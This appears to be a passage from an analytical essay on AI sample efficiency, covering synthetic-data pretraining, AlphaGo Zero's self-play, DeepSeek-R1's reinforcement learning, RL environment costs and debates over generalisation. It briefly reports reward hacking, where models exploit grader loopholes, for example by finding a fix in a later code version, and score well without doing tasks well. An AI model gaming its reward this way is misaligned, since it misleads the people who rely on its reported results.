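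Other methods saved less data. Xu and colleagues hid random words in the input as an extra training task, which was worth about 1.3 times as much data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rewrite each document up to 32 times, which was worth 1.48 times as much data. Inserting the model's explanations between parts of a document raised this to 1.80. However, the model that wrote the text was Llama 3.1, which had trained on trillions of tokens. The researchers argue that the gain doesn't come only from Llama's knowledge and would hold if the writing model had seen only the same data as the model being trained, but they haven't trained such a writing model from scratch.

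Even with the 12.9-fold saving, the model with 150,000 times a person's data would still need more than 11,000 times as much as a person. Multiplying that saving by the factor of 8.5 from the Chinchilla calculation would count some of the benefit of extra parameters twice.

Model size is also an obstacle. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained in 2025 had 35 parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, a 30-trillion-token dataset would need about a quadrillion parameters, 200 times as many as Patel estimates for a frontier model. These methods make more sense when the dataset is small and valuable.

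Kim and colleagues tested such a case by giving an existing 3-billion-parameter model further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They say their method needed 17.5 times less data, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the single model used another group's published settings. Training in smaller batches was enough to raise the score on the same 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The result is still encouraging for the optimists, because models need to learn many specialised skills for which good data is scarce, and compute may well be cheaper there than more examples.

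### Better data and better recipes

Developers can also improve the text itself. Patel had suspected that this explained most of the recent progress, and in September 2026 Patel and Han published a direct test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative open model recipe (an architecture and its training settings) and a representative public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection of pages that a trained classifier picked out as useful.

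They then trained the old recipes on the new data and the new recipes on the old data, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest budget, the newest data matched the performance of the oldest with 12.0 times less compute, and the newest recipe matched the oldest with 3.7 times less. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and a simple sum of them explained 88% of the variation in scores.

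These are gains in compute efficiency, which Epoch AI defines as needing less training compute for the same capability. Compute efficiency can rise while sample efficiency falls, and vice versa. The ensembles above use far more compute to learn from less text. By contrast, the Chinchilla model used a similar amount of training compute to a model four times its size and outperformed it by training on four times as much text.

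The larger gain also came from choosing better text, which is little evidence about whether the models had become better learners. If a filter keeps the best tenth of a web archive, training on that tenth takes less compute because the text is better, but someone still has to collect the whole archive. The 3.7-fold gain from recipes is more relevant to the sample-efficiency objection, but it is smaller when measured in tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so if both fell by the same factor, the 2019 recipe would need only about 1.9 times as many tokens as the 2025 one, a very small improvement for six years of work.

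Patel and Han warn against reading their result as proof that research on models hardly mattered. Many innovations kept very large training runs from breaking down, and an experiment on small models can't detect that benefit. The study also left out synthetic data, expert-written material and RL. Its largest runs used roughly a million times less compute than GPT-4.

### Small experiments and frontier models

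A small experiment can establish that a method works and compare it fairly with an alternative, because researchers can repeat the run and tune both methods. But it can't show how large the gain will be at the frontier, and may underestimate or overestimate it. In one study that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, so a test at the smaller scale alone would have badly underestimated the later gain. Small tests may instead overestimate the benefit of careful filtering. Patel and Han suggest that filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model can train on plenty of mediocre text without harm.

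The fixed-data results look more stable, within a narrow range. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and found a roughly fivefold saving in data each time. Their fitted curves predict that the saving will persist, but a 30-trillion-token dataset is nearly 19,000 times larger than their biggest. Even if the prediction holds, the new recipe improves with data at the same rate as the old one, from a better starting point. If a learner improved at a faster rate, its advantage would grow with the dataset.

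### Learning a language from a prompt

Aschenbrenner's best example of efficient learning was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that learned Kalamang from a grammar book and some translated sentences in its prompt. Google reported that the model could then translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The comparison is fairly even because the model and the person had both already learned a great deal and got the same new data.

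Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all of the improvement came from the book's example sentences and their translations, and very little from its explanations of grammar. They also got comparable results by training a conventional translation model on the examples. So the test is weak evidence that a model can read a rule in a textbook and apply it, the way Aschenbrenner imagined a person studying mathematics.

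Gemini's Kalamang result is still fairly good evidence that a pretrained model can learn a narrow skill from a small amount of material. The result is less remarkable because a conventional translation model could do the same, but Gemini still needed little material. Aschenbrenner's "missing middle" still applies, since Gemini retained nothing it learned about Kalamang beyond the prompt.

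## Self-play, reinforcement learning and the record of AI systems to 2026

The fixed-data experiments all tested ways to get more out of text that people had already written. Reinforcement learning (RL) can produce new training data instead. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go without using any human games. Amodei cited it in 2024 as one way around a data shortage.

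### How AlphaGo Zero made its own data

In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a program with a single neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who will win. Its parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. The program improves them by repeating a loop:

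1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations from the current position. These concentrate on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far. The moves that get the most simulations are usually better than the network's first guess.
2. The program picks its moves this way for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. It stores each position together with the share of simulations each move received and the eventual result.
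4. Training adjusts the network to match these records more closely.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best earlier version. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

Leaving out a small penalty on large parameters, the network learns by minimising

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p

Here z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of that result, π is the share of simulations a move received, and p is the probability the network gave it. The first term shrinks as the forecasts improve, and the second shrinks as the network's first guesses approach the search's choices. A better network then makes the next search stronger. The program uses compute to make data, because every position it analyses becomes a training example of better play than the network could manage without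 searching.

After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on expert human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was playing better than it within 24 hours. In Go, generated data was better than human data, which is very good evidence for Amodei's claim about supply.

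AlphaGo Zero is much weaker evidence about sample efficiency. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games in his life, or five or six a day for 25 years, which is plausible for a professional. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, 98 times Lee's total, and a larger version played 29 million over 40 days, 580 times his total.

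This comparison leaves out some help that Lee had. People built up their knowledge of Go over thousands of years and passed it on in proverbs and books. Lee could learn patterns efficiently from teachers, without replaying all the games behind them, while AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover that knowledge without a teacher. It mastered ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn early, only late in its training.

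Data efficiency improved between versions. The program that beat Lee had effectively learned from at least 100 million games against itself and 160,000 human games, while AlphaGo Zero became stronger with about a twentieth as many. A better algorithm can therefore reduce the need for data, though in this case a large gap remained.

AlphaGo Zero also had a perfect verifier. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal, what position follows and who has won. The researchers still had to choose a scoring system suited to a program, because the usual human ones aren't well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their territory. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos questioned how far the method would extend beyond games, for example to a street full of unpredictable pedestrians. Silver and Hassabis were more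 hopeful in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), but they too suggested uses that were "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

In mathematics, RL can reward a model for correct answers instead of for beating an opponent. The best openly documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by taking a pretrained model and training it further with RL alone, using no human-written solutions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The score reached 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common one.

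A longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the details of the training. The model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a point if its final answer was right, plus credit for following the required format. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 answers follow the required format and 4 of them are right. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes the reasoning that led to the 4 right answers more likely. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but its attempts grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

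Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. AlphaGo Zero played about as many games in its first three days.

If all 16 attempts fail, they get the same reward, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs some initial chance of success as well as a verifier. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 28% of the time, and a group of 128 does so 92% of the time. At a rate of one in 10,000, even a group of 128 would include a success only about 1% of the time.

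R1-Zero's initial chance of solving problems came from pretraining. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek credits this training for the model's ability to produce plausible first attempts. Some of the web pages in the training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero could do without human solutions during RL only because, unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

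Trial and error works less well when the starting model is weaker. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model reached 47.0% on the same exam with RL alone, while the same base model reached 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on the larger model's output. Xiaomi later got 56.4% from a 7-billion-parameter model using RL alone, so better training can partly make up for smaller size. Still, the 32-billion comparison suggests that a model learns faster from good examples than from its own attempts, and some other learner has to produce those examples first.

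The need to check answers also limits the method. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because they were hard to check. For tasks such as writing, it used a second model to score the answers, and found that longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. It therefore limited this kind of training to a few hundred steps and relied on human-annotated examples.

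### What the practice costs in human work

Written questions with known answers are cheap compared with realistic practice at office work. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (January 2026), written by Barber and Denain for Epoch AI, draws on interviews and written answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers. An RL environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, in which the model can act. Each task comes with instructions and an automatic grader.

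Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. One supplier estimated that developers then spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each task. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

The people interviewed said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Graders need many rounds of repair because models find loopholes. In one kind of programming task, a careless setup lets the model find the fix in a later version of the code. Tasks also need the right difficulty, and several people wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

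Dwarkesh Patel puts the number of attempts per task at hundreds to thousands, but it can be lower. R1-Zero went through its questions about 1.6 times, making roughly 26 attempts at each. That is still far more than a student makes, and R1-Zero had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Patel describes RL as using compute and a verifier to find good data, which the model then learns to predict much as it learned to predict web text. If that description is right, RL changes where the data comes from but leaves the model about as inefficient at learning as before.

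### Does the practice generalise?

Amodei replies that broad practice will generalise, as broad pretraining did. He told Patel that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them. If he is right, each new skill should take less to teach as the range of practice grows.

DeepSeek's scores allow a partial check. R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, had a stage of RL focused on reasoning. During that stage, its AIME score rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to everyday requests, rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%, and its score on Arena-Hard, a similar test, fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. R1 also improved little at software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little RL because the tests took too long to run.

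Smaller models sometimes failed to generalise even from one year's exam to the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several RL-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Most showed no significant improvement, and two that did better on the 2024 AIME largely lost their advantage on the 2025 exam. A third model improved reliably across the tests.

Amodei would expect narrow training on mathematics to generalise poorly, so none of this refutes him, and later evidence about broader training matters more. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transferred less well to other abilities, which may be why demand was moving towards coding and office work. In September 2026 Forethought still judged that generalisation from RL was "fairly limited". Amodei's claim about Anthropic's models may well be true, but he gave no measurements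 to support it.

### The record to late 2026

AI systems kept improving after developers turned to RL. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of the group's findings, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer architecture, at least on some benchmarks. In 2025 OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, because it focused on the later stages of training a smaller model.

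Aschenbrenner had warned that progress would plateau at the data wall unless developers found something new. They did, and progress continued. This is strong evidence against the idea that a shortage of human text would stop progress, although developers may not have met the full shortage yet, since Epoch AI's median forecast for using up that text was 2028.

Benchmark scores don't measure how much practice went into each improvement. A model could score higher because it learned more from each example, or because its developer bought ten times as many environments. Amodei told Patel that performance on many kinds of RL tasks rises with the logarithm of training time, the same relationship Altman described for resources in general. Progress can be rapid under that relationship if spending grows fast enough. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI's spending on research compute would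 roughly double in 2026, to about $19 billion.

Amodei said in the same February 2026 interview that models had gone furthest in coding, which along with mathematics had supplied the most practice tasks. They were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but he called this a "very weak criterion" because engineers also set up systems, test features and write documents. Patel replied that he had not yet seen the flood of new software one might expect from such tools.

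Leading models also had different strengths. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's overall capability index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record on the mathematics index. Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. Such differences would follow if ability depends heavily on what each company chose to have its model practise, but other differences between the models could also produce them.

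A direct test of sample efficiency would count the examples a model needed to match a person at a skill it had never practised. Epoch AI's indices don't measure this, and their scores are compatible with Patel's view that developers made progress mainly by widening the training data.

### Whether the inefficiency matters

A company can spread the cost of training a model over all its uses, so it can spend far more on teaching a skill than an employer would spend on training one person. Suppose the training takes 10,000 tasks, each costing $2,000 to make and $2,400 in compute. The total of $44 million comes to 4.4 cents per use over a billion uses, but $440 per use over 100,000. The economics are therefore excellent for common work and poor for rare or rapidly changing work, unless practice at common tasks carries over to it.

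The more ambitious answer is that automated researchers will find a better learning algorithm. Forethought expects them to search for one using digital tasks, test it on other digital tasks and a few real ones, and keep whatever transfers. Candidates include better training methods, models that can build new internal representations while they work, and synthetic data based on a small number of real examples. Forethought finds it encouraging that evolution produced a learning algorithm that works for mathematics without selecting for mathematics. With such an algorithm, Forethought thinks AI could learn most jobs quickly. Four months of recordings from 1,000 people in an occupation would contain about 300 years of experience.

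Reaching that point with inefficient models is difficult. Today's models understand the Transformer partly because they have read millions of posts and programs about it. When automated researchers invent something equally important, models will have no such material to learn from. Forethought calls the resulting loss of skill a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress without stopping it. It is less confident about the earlier step of automating AI research, which limited generalisation might significantly delay.

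AI was already contributing to that work. Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days by mid-2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. But inventing a learning algorithm also requires choosing good questions and recognising important results. Forethought notes that there is much less data demonstrating good research judgement than code. Such judgement is also hard to practise, because nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was good.

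Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even successful automation of AI research wouldn't quickly make AI capable at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks isolated AI researchers would improve their test scores while losing touch with the skills the tests are meant to measure. He points out that on one well-known coding benchmark, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

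Reed's main claim is that most skills require practice and that the data for practising them often doesn't exist. There is plenty of writing about closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group, but hardly any record of the steps that worked. Better sample efficiency can't help a learner that has no samples, and simulation can't fully replace them because some information, such as whether customers will want a product, doesn't exist until someone offers them the product.

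This is a good argument against the idea that a system could master every job without leaving a data centre. It is less convincing against Forethought's position, which includes a period of collecting real-world data after the research phase. A new employee also starts with no experience of the particular job, and usually becomes competent within months. A model that learned equally fast could do the same, and many copies could pool what they learned. Reed replies that researchers couldn't identify the best learning algorithm without testing it on varied real problems. Forethought's plan to test across very different kinds of software partly meets this objection, but software gives quick feedback, and an algorithm selected because it learns well from quick feedback might do badly where results take years.

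Reed's argument also undermines the view that inefficient learning doesn't matter. If a skill can only be learned through real negotiations or product launches, each example is slow and expensive to get, and a company can't produce a million of them by buying more compute. A learner that needs ten thousand examples might then never get enough, even if one that needs only ten could acquire the skill.
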